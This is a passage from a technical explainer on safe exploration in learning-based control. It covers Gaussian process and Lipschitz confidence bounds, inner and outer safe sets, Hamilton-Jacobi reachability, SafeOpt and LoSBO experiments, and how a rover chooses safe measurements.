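F_n contains infinitely many functions, so a planner can't check them one by one. This step uses a method from another paper by the same authors, *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025). The method draws N complete functions at random from the Gaussian process and simulates the system under each.

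A finite sample will almost certainly miss f* itself, but it may contain a function close to it. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a single draw is within a distance r of f* everywhere. The probability that N independent draws all miss is then at most (1 − p)^N. To bring this down to δ/2, one needs

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p).

The other half of δ covers the chance that the bound p is wrong. With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, about 3,000 draws are enough. However, p falls quickly as r gets smaller. For Matérn kernels, which are commonly used in Gaussian process models of fairly rough functions, the bound on the number of draws N grows exponentially with a power of 1/r. A test with a simulated car used samples of 200, 20,000 and 20 million functions.

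The method then draws a ball around each simulated state to cover the remaining error. If the noise is at most w and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, the radius after k steps is

(r + w) · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)),

provided that the unknown part of the dynamics adds directly to the next state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true state is inside at least one of the balls at every step. For r = 1 centimetre, L = 1.1 and no noise, the radius after ten steps is about 16 centimetres. If the model's whole error were 20 centimetres and the planner carried all of it forward in this way, the radius would be about 3.2 metres. Sampling avoids most of this growth because each simulation uses the same function from start to finish.

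The planner searches for one sequence of control inputs that keeps all the balls inside the constraints. The result is pessimistic because the same sequence must work for every sampled function. If each function could have its own sequence, the planner would accept state s in the ramp example without determining which way to steer. During operation, the planner also discards any function whose predictions differ from the observed motion by more than is possible for a function within r of f*. In the car-racing experiment of *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, computing a control sequence took about 32 milliseconds.

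The outer set needs the opposite correction, because a state may be safe under f* but narrowly unsafe under every sampled function. A planner that only checked the samples could then rule out a safe state. It should instead relax the constraints by the radius of the balls and keep the state if the relaxed constraints hold under at least one sampled function. An ε margin at least as large as the radius has the same effect, because a policy that is safe under f* with that margin is still safe under the nearby sample.

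### Safety as a game in continuous time

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the standard way to compute safe sets for vehicles, which move continuously. It assigns each state x a number V(x), the lowest value q will ever take if the controller keeps that minimum as high as possible. The system can stay safe from x exactly when V(x) ≥ 0. For the robot braking in front of a wall, V is the distance left once it has stopped, p − v²/(2ū).

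*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* adds an unknown error d to the dynamics. The error depends on the state, and a Gaussian process learns it from the difference between predicted and observed motion. Its confidence intervals give a set D(x) of possible errors at each state. The paper then treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep q high and an opponent picks errors from D(x) to push it down. The value function solves

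0 = min{ q(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d in D(x) of ∇V · f(x, u, d) },

where f(x, u, d) is the velocity of the state and ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest. The term q(x) − V keeps V from exceeding the present value of q. The other term is the rate at which V changes when the controller makes its best move against the worst error. One solves the equation on a grid for longer and longer time horizons until V stops changing, and the states with V ≥ 0 form the inner set.

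Suppose the robot approaches the wall at 10 metres per second with brakes that can slow it by 4.5 metres per second squared, and an unknown slope adds or subtracts up to 0.5. In the worst case it slows by 4 and needs 12.5 metres to stop. In the best case it slows by 5 and needs 10 metres. At this speed, distances of 12.5 metres or more are in the inner set, and distances from 10 up to 12.5 metres are in the gap between the inner and outer sets. Replacing the min over errors with a max would give the outer set.

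Unlike at state s, full braking is the best action whatever the slope, so there is no need to guess the slope. The paper similarly assumes in general that the error adds to the motion in a way that doesn't depend on the action. For a given ∇V, the best action is then the same for every error, so the order of the max and the min doesn't matter. But the opponent can still change the error from moment to moment, so the inner set may be smaller than necessary.

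The controller can take any action while V > 0 and must take the safest action only when V reaches zero. This is safe if D(x) contains the true error everywhere, but the paper proves a weaker condition is enough: if D(x) contains the true error at all states where V equals some level α ≥ 0, the safest actions keep the system where V ≥ α. A vehicle that detects that its model is failing near the edge of the inner set can therefore retreat to a higher level of V. In one experiment, a small quadrotor was learning to fly up and down near the ground when the researchers switched on a fan it had never encountered. An online check of the model kept the quadrotor away from the region where its predictions had become unreliable, whereas without the check the disturbance could drive it into the ground.

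### Safe sets straight from trajectories

The game above needs an approximate model to start from. Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, do without one. They use the fact that, when there is no opponent, the dynamics enter the equation for V only through the Hamiltonian

H(x, p) = max over u of p · f(x, u),

where p stands for ∇V. H is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V. Any lower bound on H gives a lower bound on V, and hence an inner set.

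Their data are recorded points, each with a state x_i, an action u_i and the resulting velocity v_i. If the velocity can change by at most L per unit of distance, then taking action u_i at x instead of x_i gives a velocity within L·‖x − x_i‖ of v_i. In the worst case the action raises V at the rate

p · v_i − L · ‖x − x_i‖ · ‖p‖.

The data-driven Hamiltonian is the largest of these numbers over all the recorded points. Suppose V rises towards the east at a rate of 1 per metre and L is 2 per second. A recorded point 0.1 metres away with an eastward velocity of 0.5 metres per second guarantees a rate of 0.3 per second. Another point, 0.3 metres away with a velocity of 0.8 metres per second, guarantees only 0.2. The controller would therefore repeat the action from the nearer point. The controller again commits to one action before the worst case applies, as S^p requires.

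Choi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt forward as it moves from hovering to cruising. After 20 rounds of simulated flights, all of them safe, the inner set covered 51.6% of the volume of the true safe set. They used earlier flight data to estimate the limits on how fast the velocity can change, and the guarantee depends on those estimates. The grid computation is slow, taking about 40 minutes per round on a graphics processor even with only three state variables.

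A single Lipschitz constant has to cover the place where the dynamics change fastest, which makes the method too cautious everywhere else. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, replace it with the local uncertainty of a Gaussian process. With mean velocity μ(x, u) and covariance Σ(x, u), their lower bound is

max over u of { p · μ(x, u) − β · √(pᵀ Σ(x, u) p) },

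where β sets the level of confidence. The maximum runs over all the allowed actions, including those that nobody has tried. On a benchmark with random polynomial dynamics and 50 noise-free data points, this recovered 92.4% of the true safe set, compared with 11.4% for the earlier method, even though the earlier method received a Lipschitz constant computed from the true dynamics. The result depends heavily on the choice of Gaussian process, and a Matérn kernel recovered only 57.0%. The guarantee is also of a different kind. It holds with a chosen probability if the true dynamics are a typical draw from the Gaussian process, which nobody can check from the data alone. The polynomial dynamics were not such a draw, but the computed sets still stayed inside the true one.

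Neither paper builds an outer set, which would need an upper bound on H. Recorded points and a Lipschitz constant for the state aren't enough to get this bound, because an untried action might raise V faster than any recorded action. The bound also requires a limit on the velocity or on how much it can change with the action. The Gaussian process already covers untried actions, so changing the minus sign in its formula to a plus gives an upper bound on H, and therefore an outer set at the same level of confidence.

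## When the true safe set lies between the two

The true safe set lies between S^p and S^o provided the model is well-calibrated. When the constraint is unknown, this means l_n(x) ≤ q(x) ≤ u_n(x) at every state x and after every measurement n. When the dynamics are unknown, it means f* is in F_n for every n. The proofs are short, but finding bounds that meet the condition is much harder.

### The proofs

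Take the unknown constraint first. If x is in S^p, then q(x) ≥ l_n(x) ≥ 0, so x is safe. If x is safe, then u_n(x) ≥ q(x) ≥ 0, so x is in S^o. Therefore

{l_n ≥ 0} ⊆ {q ≥ 0} ⊆ {u_n ≥ 0}.

The Lipschitz step can't add an unsafe state to the inner set if L is valid. If a state z certifies x, then q(x) ≥ q(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ l_n(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves safety for a whole run by induction. The seed is safe by assumption, and each round adds only states that the Lipschitz step certifies from the previous set.

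Applying the reach and return conditions preserves the order of the three sets. A trajectory that stays inside a set also stays inside any larger set, so if the rover can reach a state and return without leaving {l_n ≥ 0}, it can also do so without leaving {q ≥ 0}. The same holds for {q ≥ 0} and the larger set {u_n ≥ 0}.

GoOSE's seed-limited outer set is an exception, since it can leave out safe states such as cell 4 in the row of nine cells. It does contain every state that the rover could certify after learning q to within ε. If q(z) − ε − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0, then u_n(z) − ε − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0.

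When the dynamics are unknown, if x is in S^p, then a single policy is safe from x under every model in F_n. These models include f*, so the policy is safe in reality. If x is truly safe, then some policy is safe from x under f*. Since f* is in F_n, x is also in S^o.

The same ordering holds for the step-by-step version. F_n(x, u) contains the true next state, so its worst member is at least as bad as that state and its best member is at least as good. If G* is the value computed from f* alone, then G^o ≤ G* ≤ G for every state-action pair. Every pair with G = 0 is therefore truly safe, and every truly safe pair has G^o = 0.

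### Every state and every step

All the intervals must be right at once, and making each one right 99% of the time doesn't ensure that. Suppose a map has 1,000 cells and each interval independently has a 1% chance of missing the true value. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The planner makes this worse because it searches for states with l_n ≥ 0, so it is likely to find an unsafe state whose lower bound is too high by chance.

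A similar problem arises over time, because with running bounds a single bad interval can certify an unsafe state for the rest of the run. The rover also chooses where to measure based on earlier readings, and the bounds have to stay valid whatever it chooses.

The theorems therefore guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval is correct at every state and time throughout the run. If the intervals are all correct, the rest of the guarantee holds with certainty. With δ = 0.01, at most about 100 of 10,000 runs should contain a wrong interval. Not all of those runs end in an accident, since the rover may never go near the state where the interval is wrong, but the theorems don't limit the number of violations in such a run.

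*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* stresses that this probability comes from the measurement noise, while q is fixed. It doesn't cover the chance that the user supplied a wrong Lipschitz constant or chose an unsuitable model. In either case, the actual failure rate can be far above δ.

### What the margin changes

To allow for the tolerance ε, algorithms often use a smaller outer set, the ε-optimistic set {u_n − ε ≥ 0}. If q(x) ≥ ε, then u_n(x) ≥ ε, so this set contains every state that is safe with a margin of at least ε, but it may omit safe states with a smaller margin. With a limit of 25 degrees and ε = 1 degree, a slope of 24.5 degrees has q = 0.5. If its upper bound is 0.8, the set excludes the slope even though the model is correct and the slope is safe. A state's absence from the set therefore shows only that its q is below ε.

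### Gaussian process bounds

For an unknown constraint, Prajapat and colleagues use intervals of the form μ_n(x) ± √β_n · σ_n(x), with

√β_n = B + 4σ√(γ_n + 1 + log(1/p)).

The symbols are as follows:

- μ_n(x) and σ_n(x) are the Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation at x after n measurements.
- B is an upper bound on the norm of q, a measure of how large and how rough q is.
- σ, without a subscript, is the noise level. The tails of the noise must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
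- γ_n is the most information that any n measurements could give about q. It usually grows more slowly than n because nearby measurements partly repeat each other.
- p is the allowed probability of failure, which plays the role of δ.

The norm depends on the kernel k, a function that sets how closely the model relates the values of q at two points. The kernel defines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of finite sums of the functions k(·, x_i) with weights α_i, and limits of such sums. The squared norm of a finite sum is the sum of α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j) over all i and j.

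A small B rules out sudden drops, because they make the norm large. For example, if k is 1 at each of two neighbouring points and 0.99 between the pair, a function that equals 1 at both points can have a norm as low as about 1.0, but a function that falls from 1 at one point to −1 at the other must have a norm of at least 14.1.

With B = 10, σ = 0.1, γ_n = 20 and p = 0.01, √β_n is about 12. Most of this comes from B. Reducing p from one in a hundred to one in a million raises √β_n by only 3%, whereas doubling B nearly doubles it. A cautious p therefore widens the confidence bounds only slightly, but it can't make up for a B that is too small.

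The factor 4 is also larger than necessary. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* gives a version with √2 in its place, and recommends replacing γ_n with a quantity computed from the actual measurement points. Prajapat and colleagues use this second form for unknown dynamics:

√β_n = B + √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(m/δ)).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, and I is the identity matrix. Each of the state's m coordinates has its own Gaussian process and gets a failure probability of δ/m, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ.

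Other work has relaxed the noise assumption. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) computes noise bounds for many kinds of noise, but still assumes a known norm. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) assumes bounded noise and derives a tight bound that holds with certainty, so no δ is needed.

### Bounds from a Lipschitz constant

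Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, need no norm bound. They estimate q(x) by a weighted average of the readings taken within a distance λ of x. Let κ_n(x) be the total weight of those readings. If all the weights are equal, this is simply how many there are. For a single constraint and κ_n above 1, the error is at most

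Lλ + (2σ/√κ_n) · √(ln(D·√(1 + κ_n)/δ)),

where D is the number of options the learner can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all options and all times together.

The first term allows for the difference between q at x and q where the learner took the readings, which is at most Lλ. The second covers noise and shrinks as readings accumulate. With L = 2 per metre, λ = 0.25 metres, σ = 0.1, D = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, one nearby reading gives an error bound of about 1.19, and 25 readings give about 0.65. More readings cannot bring the bound below Lλ = 0.5. A smaller λ lowers this floor but leaves fewer readings to average. If no readings are within λ, the error bound is infinite, and only the Lipschitz step can certify the state.

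The user still has to know L's value. Yang and colleagues describe a statistical method that fits an extreme-value distribution to the steepest slopes in the data. They also suggest starting with too large an L, which can stop exploration early, and lowering it until the results are reasonable, but never below the true value. However, the procedure gives the user no way to detect when L has fallen below that value. Estimating L during exploration also requires measurements, which must be safe before the estimate is available.

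Engineers who understand a machine well can use its physics to set the bounds. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing ranges wide enough to include the real values of quantities such as mass, friction and damping. F_n then consists of the models with parameters in those ranges, so an engineer can check whether the calibration condition holds.

### Hand-picked multipliers

In practice, researchers have often skipped the formula for √β_n. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* found that all the implementations of SafeOpt and its variants that it knew of used a heuristic instead, often a fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4. The rover simulations with SafeMDP used 2. (The paper writes β for the multiplier itself, which is √β_n here.)

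Its first test used 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, the researchers generated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set, and checked whether the interval with a multiplier of 2 contained the whole function. On average, the interval failed to do so for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely between functions.

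The test was demanding because the readings covered only a quarter of the range on which the researchers checked the intervals, but safe exploration depends on predictions beyond the data. Far from any reading, σ_n is close to 1 for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, so using a multiplier of 2 means assuming that q lies between about −2 and 2, but a function with a norm of 10 can be as high as 10 or as low as −10.

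The researchers then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function. With a multiplier of 2, it broke the constraint in 2,862 runs. With the computed multiplier and the correct norm, it never did. With the computed multiplier but an assumed norm of 2.5, it broke the constraint in 1,338 runs, although δ was 0.01. This function turned out to be the worst of 100 that they tested:

| Method | Runs with violations, all functions | Runs with violations, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
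|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance is how far the chosen option rises above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best possible. Guessing a large B is an impractical way to stay safe, since doubling the correct value kept two-thirds of the runs from starting. Even with the correct B, nearly a third never started.

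The correct norm isn't enough either if the kernel is wrong. When the model assumed that functions varied over distances four times longer than they really did, violations reappeared. (The two failure rates that the paper gives for this test contradict each other.)

The paper's authors know of no way to get a numerical value for B from realistic prior knowledge. An engineer may know how quickly a motor's temperature can rise, but this doesn't translate into a norm. Their first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, computes the multiplier properly and so still needs B. Their second, LoSBO, leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety check. If the rover reads y at z and the noise is never larger than E, LoSBO certifies every x with

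y − E − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0.

This is the Lipschitz step with y − E as the lower bound at z. If L and E are correct, every x that passes is safe. The rover in the row of nine cells used bounds of this kind.

The Gaussian process then only helps LoSBO choose the next measurement. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) points out that users can therefore tune the multiplier without endangering safety. They can take L from physical knowledge or from an accurate simulation. But LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee about how much it will explore, although it explored well in the tests.

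LoSBO can also cause false alarms. If q is 0.05 at some spot and the noise is −0.1, the rover measures −0.05 and may make an emergency stop on safe ground. The researchers avoided this in their experiments by setting E to twice the real noise limit.

### Estimating the norm, or doing without it

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate B from the data. They generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings up to noise, sort them by norm and choose a value near the top of the list. With their settings, they can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the next one. As readings accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate becomes tighter. The more obvious estimate, the norm of the fitted curve, tends to be too low because the curve is smooth wherever there are no data.

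In tests on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the new method underestimated the norm of only two. In a separate example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt violated the constraint when it assumed a norm of 1, and explored too slowly to find the best option when it assumed 25. The new method found the best option without a violation. It also computes norms for small regions around the readings, which helps because functions are often roughest in unsafe areas that the learner never needs to enter.

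The theorem assumes that the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nature's distribution is unknown and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about q. The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's. With their settings, a run is guaranteed to be safe with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this holds only with 99% confidence over the choice of random functions.

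*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) does not use the norm. The user chooses a set of building-block functions and a distribution for their weights. The algorithm draws many random functions, adjusts each to fit the readings, and takes the lowest and highest values at each point as l_n and u_n. The number of draws depends on how many points the bounds cover. For one constraint at 100 points, with a failure probability of 10% and 99% confidence, about 2,300 functions are enough.

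The building blocks can include jumps, so the model can represent ledges in a rover's terrain. But the bounds account for ledges only if the chosen distribution produces them often enough. The theorem assumes that, given the readings, q is another draw from the same distribution as the sampled functions. It also covers each iteration separately, so guaranteeing safety for a whole run would require dividing the failure probability among the iterations. Tokmak and colleagues used the bounds to tune the controller of a real pendulum without any violations.

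In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) object that treating q as random is often inappropriate in control, where q is a fixed but unknown function. They estimate its norm from how the norm of the fitted curve grows as the measurement points get closer together. Suppose the squared norm is 60, then 80, then 90 as the spacing is halved twice. If the increases keep halving, the squared norm approaches 100, which gives an estimated norm of 10.

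This works for common kernels of limited smoothness, provided that q is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It also requires that readings are noise-free and that measuring is safe everywhere. Both conditions can hold for a function that runs on a computer, such as a slow controller that engineers want to replace with a fast approximation. Neither holds for a rover on unknown ground, because its sensors are noisy and some of the ground may be unsafe to visit.

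Conformal calibration instead sets the multiplier from past errors. The user holds back some readings, divides each prediction error by the model's stated uncertainty, and sorts the ratios. With 99 held-back readings, the 95th smallest ratio gives an interval that contains the next reading with at least 95% probability. The method needs no norm or Lipschitz constant and works even for a poor model, although the intervals may be wide.

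Conformal prediction requires the next reading to be exchangeable with the held-back ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A rover breaks this condition if it takes its calibration readings inside S^p and then relies on the intervals at the edge. The guarantee also covers only a single new reading, whereas safety requires the bounds on q to hold everywhere. One can instead calibrate on the largest error across a whole map, but then each calibration example must be a complete map of similar terrain. For example, maps of 99 craters could support a claim about a hundredth if all 100 came from the same population.

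### When a wrong model is still safe

Calibration is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give a weaker condition for unknown dynamics:

max over x′ in F_n(x, u) of min over u′ of G(x′, u′) ≥ min over u′ of G(f*(x, u), u′)

for every state-action pair. G is higher when danger is closer, so the model's worst next state must be at least as dangerous as the real one. (The sentence that introduces the formula in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round.)

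To see why this is enough, take a pair with G(x, u) = 0. By the risky Bellman equation, x meets the constraint and the left-hand side is 0. The right-hand side can't be negative, so it is also 0. The rover therefore has an action with G = 0 at the state it actually reaches, and the same argument applies from there.

Suppose the model predicts that the sand will drag the rover between 10 and 20 centimetres towards a cliff on each move, but it actually drags it 5, so the true next state is outside F_n(x, u). If being nearer the cliff is never safer, the inner set is still safe, because the rover has planned for more drag than occurs. Nobody can check the condition without knowing f*, but the example shows that errors in the cautious direction don't make the inner set unsafe.

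In this example, even the model's best case is worse than the truth, so the outer set S^o may leave out a narrow path that the rover could really drive. To ensure that S^o includes such paths, the model's best next state must be at least as good as the real one.

For an unknown constraint, the inner set lies within the true safe set if l_n ≤ q, and the outer set contains the true safe set if q ≤ u_n. If q is −1 at some spot and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3, the upper bound is valid but the lower bound is not, so the rover may drive there and tip over. If q is 2 and the interval runs from −4 to −1, the lower bound is valid but the upper bound is not, so S^o leaves out safe ground. This doesn't harm the rover, but its planners may give up on a rock it could have reached. They are unlikely to discover the mistake, because they have no reason to send the rover towards ground the model has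 ruled out.

The first kind of failure can destroy the rover and the second only loses some of its work, so it makes sense to allow them different probabilities, for example 0.001 for l_n and 0.05 for u_n. With a Gaussian process, choosing a smaller failure probability p widens the bound only slightly, because p appears only inside a logarithm.

### Bounds that cross

If the model is well-calibrated, every interval computed for a state contains q(x), so the highest lower bound can't exceed the lowest upper bound. Suppose an early interval for some state runs from 0.8 to 1.4, and a later one from −0.1 to 0.5. The running bounds are then l_n = 0.8 and u_n = 0.5. q(x) can't lie in both intervals, so at least one is wrong.

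Comparing neighbouring states gives a similar check on L. If readings one metre apart are 2.0 and 0.5, each within 0.1 of the truth, then q changes by at least 1.3 between them, so an assumed L of 1 per metre must be too small. For unknown dynamics, the equivalent sign is an empty F_n, which means that no model fits all the intervals.

Software should test explicitly for a negative width u_n − l_n. Otherwise, an algorithm that measures only where the width is at least ε will skip those points, as if q were already known precisely there. A sensible response is to stop expanding, return to the seed and recompute the bounds with a larger B or L. Deleting only the latest interval isn't enough, since the earlier one may be wrong.

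The check can reveal a bad model, but passing it doesn't confirm that the model is good, because the intervals can all be wrong in the same direction without crossing. This can happen especially at places the rover has never visited, where new readings hardly change the intervals. A bad lower bound may therefore go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

### Rounding errors

Even if f* and q are known exactly, computers usually only approximate control invariant sets. The inner set then has to err on the small side and the outer set on the large side.

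A robot driving towards a wall has brakes that slow it by exactly 4 metres per second squared, so at speed v it needs v²/8 metres to stop. One grid cell covers distances to the wall from 12 to 13 metres and speeds from 9 to 10 metres per second. At the centre of the cell, the robot needs about 11.3 metres and has 12.5, so a test there would count the cell as safe. But when the robot is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, it needs 12.5 metres. The inner set should exclude the cell, since part of it is unsafe, and the outer set should include it, since part of it is safe.

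The same rule applies to a computed value function. If the computed V is within e of the true value everywhere, the states where the computed V is at least e form a valid inner set, and the states where it is at least −e form a valid outer set.

Stopping a calculation early can also be dangerous. If the risky Bellman iteration starts from G = 0 and stops too soon, some unsafe pairs still have G = 0, so the set is too large. This is acceptable for the outer set but not for the inner one.

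For an inner set to be safe at every stage, the calculation has to grow it from a region where a backup controller is known to work. Each round adds the states from which the rover can certainly return to that region without a violation. The calculation can stop after any round, because every state added so far has a safe way back.

Yang and colleagues round the motion of their simulated pendulum to a grid with steps of 0.05 radians in angle and 0.2 radians per second in speed. Their proof and record of zero violations apply to this rounded pendulum. To cover a real one, F_n(x, u) would have to include every grid cell the pendulum could enter from anywhere in the cell around x.

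For larger systems, they suggest using neural networks to represent G and the uncertain model. A network's output is approximate, so a pair with a true G of 0.01 might come out as 0. Neither inclusion is guaranteed unless someone can bound the network's error and use that bound to shrink the inner set and enlarge the outer one.

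## Shrinking the gap with safe measurements

The rover may measure only inside S^p, but the states it needs to learn about lie outside. A measurement gives information about those states only if the model relates the value of q at one place to its value at another.

Suppose the model is a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, so the covariance between two places a distance d apart is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), with ℓ = 4 metres. For simplicity, assume also that readings have no noise and that the norm of q is at most 2, so a multiplier of 2 gives valid bounds. Before the first reading, the bounds on q are −2 and 2 everywhere. The rover then reads 1.5 at its seed. Two metres away, the mean rises to 1.32 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.47, so l_n becomes 0.38, which certifies that place as safe before the rover has visited it. Eight metres away, the standard deviation is still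 0.99, and l_n rises only to −1.78.

Without continuity, the kernel would be zero between any two places, and the reading would change nothing two metres away.

### The sampling rule

For an unknown constraint, Prajapat and colleagues use a simple rule. Find any place x in S^p that the rover can reach and return from, and where

u_n(x) − l_n(x) ≥ ε.

The rover drives there, takes a reading, updates the bounds and returns to the known safe region. It repeats this until no such place is left. By then the bounds determine q to within ε everywhere the rover can safely visit.

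Earlier algorithms of this kind require the learner to measure where the interval is widest, which may be at the far end of the map. Under this rule, the planner can choose any place where the interval is at least ε wide, including one that is close by or useful for the task. If each trip out and back takes at most time T, and driving to its starting point within the safe region takes at most T_c, then n readings take at most n(T + T_c).

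### Why the readings run out

The rule has to stop eventually because a Gaussian process can yield only so much information. Let x_k be the place of the k-th reading and σ_{k−1}(x_k) the model's standard deviation there just before it. The reading varies for two reasons: the rover doesn't know q, which contributes a variance of σ²_{k−1}(x_k), and the sensor is noisy, which contributes σ². The information that the reading gives about q is

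½ log(1 + σ²_{k−1}(x_k)/σ²).

This depends on where the rover measures but not on the values it reads. With σ = 0.1 and an initial standard deviation of 1, the first reading at a spot gives 2.31 units of information, the second 0.34 and the third 0.20. Later readings at neighbouring spots also give less information, because they can be partly predicted from the first.

The sampling rule guarantees that each reading gives at least a certain amount. The interval at x_k is at most 2√β_k·σ_{k−1}(x_k) wide, where √β_k is the calibration multiplier. Since the rule requires a width of at least ε,

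σ²_{k−1}(x_k) ≥ ε²/(4β_k).

Now write s for σ²_{k−1}(x_k)/σ². The kernel is scaled so that the standard deviation never exceeds 1, so s lies between 0 and σ⁻². The curve log(1 + s) bends downwards, so over this range it lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints:

log(1 + s) ≥ s · σ² · log(1 + σ⁻²).

Combining the two inequalities shows that the k-th reading gives at least ε²/(C·β_k) units of information, where C = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²). Since β_k never decreases, n readings give at least n·ε²/(C·β_n). But they can't give more than γ_n, the most information that any n readings could provide. Therefore

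n/(β_n·γ_n) ≤ C/ε².

If β_n·γ_n grows more slowly than n, the left-hand side eventually exceeds the right, so there is a largest n that satisfies the inequality, and the rover must stop by then. The number of grid cells doesn't appear in the bound, so a finer map doesn't raise it.

This derivation doesn't assume that the intervals are calibrated, so a rover whose B is too small also stops within its bound, even though its estimate of q may be off by more than ε. The guarantees that the rover stays safe and that it explores everything it can up to the tolerance both require the intervals to be correct, which happens with probability at least 1 − p when B is valid.

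The bound is also very loose, so the theorem is better read as a proof that exploration ends than as an estimate of how long it takes. With σ = 0.1, C is about 1.73. If ε = 0.1, β_n = 144 and γ_n = 20, where the last two values correspond to the earlier calibration example, the bound is about 500,000 readings, and it is higher if γ_n has passed 20 by then. In one of Prajapat and colleagues' simulations, a car took 146 readings, even though it had to explore almost the whole map to get round a large obstacle. The comparison isn't exact, because they fixed β_n at 3 instead of using the formula.

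### Halving the tolerance

Halving ε quadruples C/ε², but the maximum number of readings rises by more than a factor of four because β_n·γ_n grows with n. If β_n·γ_n grew like √n, for example, the bound would limit √n rather than n, so halving ε would allow 16 times as many readings.

For a rover with a slope limit of 25 degrees, reducing ε from 1 degree to 0.5 degrees raises the steepest slope it can count on certifying from 24 to 24.5 degrees. This gain is small, and the worst-case number of readings grows at least fourfold, so it is worth considering the terrain when choosing ε.

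### Expanders

The rule as stated wastes readings at places where l_n is already well above zero, because those places are known to be safe and narrowing their intervals may certify nothing new. Prajapat and colleagues therefore give a second version that measures only at expanders. An expander is a place in S^p, as enlarged by the Lipschitz step, that the rover can reach and return from and where l_n(x) ≤ 0. The rover measures expanders whose intervals are at least ε wide and stops when no such expanders remain.

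The row of nine cells shows how this works if the rover can stop anywhere between cells and q changes evenly from one cell to the next. Let ε be 0.25. The reading at position 0 gives a lower bound of 1.9, which certifies everything up to position 1.9. The lower bound reaches zero there, so 1.9 is the only expander. The rover drives to it, reads 1.15, and certifies everything up to 2.95, which becomes the next expander. The rover takes nine readings, at positions 0, 1.90, 2.95, 3.57, 3.94, 4.17, 4.28, 4.34 and 4.37.

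The certified ground then ends at 4.39, where the bounds are 0 and 0.23. This interval is narrower than ε, so the rover stops. The ground is safe up to 4.6, but q falls to 0.25 at 4.1, so the rover has certified all the ground with a margin of at least ε and a little beyond it. If ε were 0.2 or less, the steps would keep getting shorter forever, because each reading leaves an interval 0.2 wide.

Under the original rule, the rover would also have to go back and measure positions such as 0.95, where the bounds are 0.95 and 2.20. Even a value of 2.20 there would certify nothing beyond 3.15.

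Measuring expanders is enough because the rover must cross the edge of the certified ground to leave it. At the edge, the Lipschitz step leaves no margin, so l_n ≤ 0 and every point there is an expander. If the intervals at the edge are narrower than ε, then u_n is also below ε there, so no route across the edge can keep q at ε or above, however wide the intervals in the interior are.

This argument holds only on continuous ground. On the original grid, the first reading certifies only cell 1, whose lower bound is 0.9. No cell is an expander, so the rover would stop after one reading. A grid-based version would need a different definition.

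Prajapat and colleagues compared three versions of their method on a simulated wheeled robot, with 40 runs across ten random maps. All three explored everything they could without a violation. The version with expanders and the Lipschitz step finished first, though it had the advantage of using the true Lipschitz constant.

The system must also be able to approach the edge and come back. The paper's counterexample is a pendulum that can turn only anticlockwise, with an unsafe region somewhere ahead. The pendulum would have to move towards the region to locate its edge, and by the time it detected the danger it could not turn back. Cars and drones can usually correct their course in time, so the theorem covers them.

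### Learning the dynamics by arriving or by missing

When the dynamics are unknown, the rover can't simply drive to an informative place, because it doesn't know exactly where its actions will take it. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat and colleagues' first algorithm looks for a policy that meets two requirements. The pessimistic one is that the policy is safe under every model in F_n. The optimistic one is that, under at least one of those models, the policy leads to a state and action where the model's interval for the next state is at least ε_d wide. The rover follows the policy for H_c steps, records every transition, updates F_n and plans again. It stops when no such policy exists.

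Suppose the plan leads to a patch of wet sand. If the rover arrives on or near the sand, it collects the intended data. If it ends up somewhere else, the model must have been uncertain at some point along the way, and the rover has recorded what happened there too.

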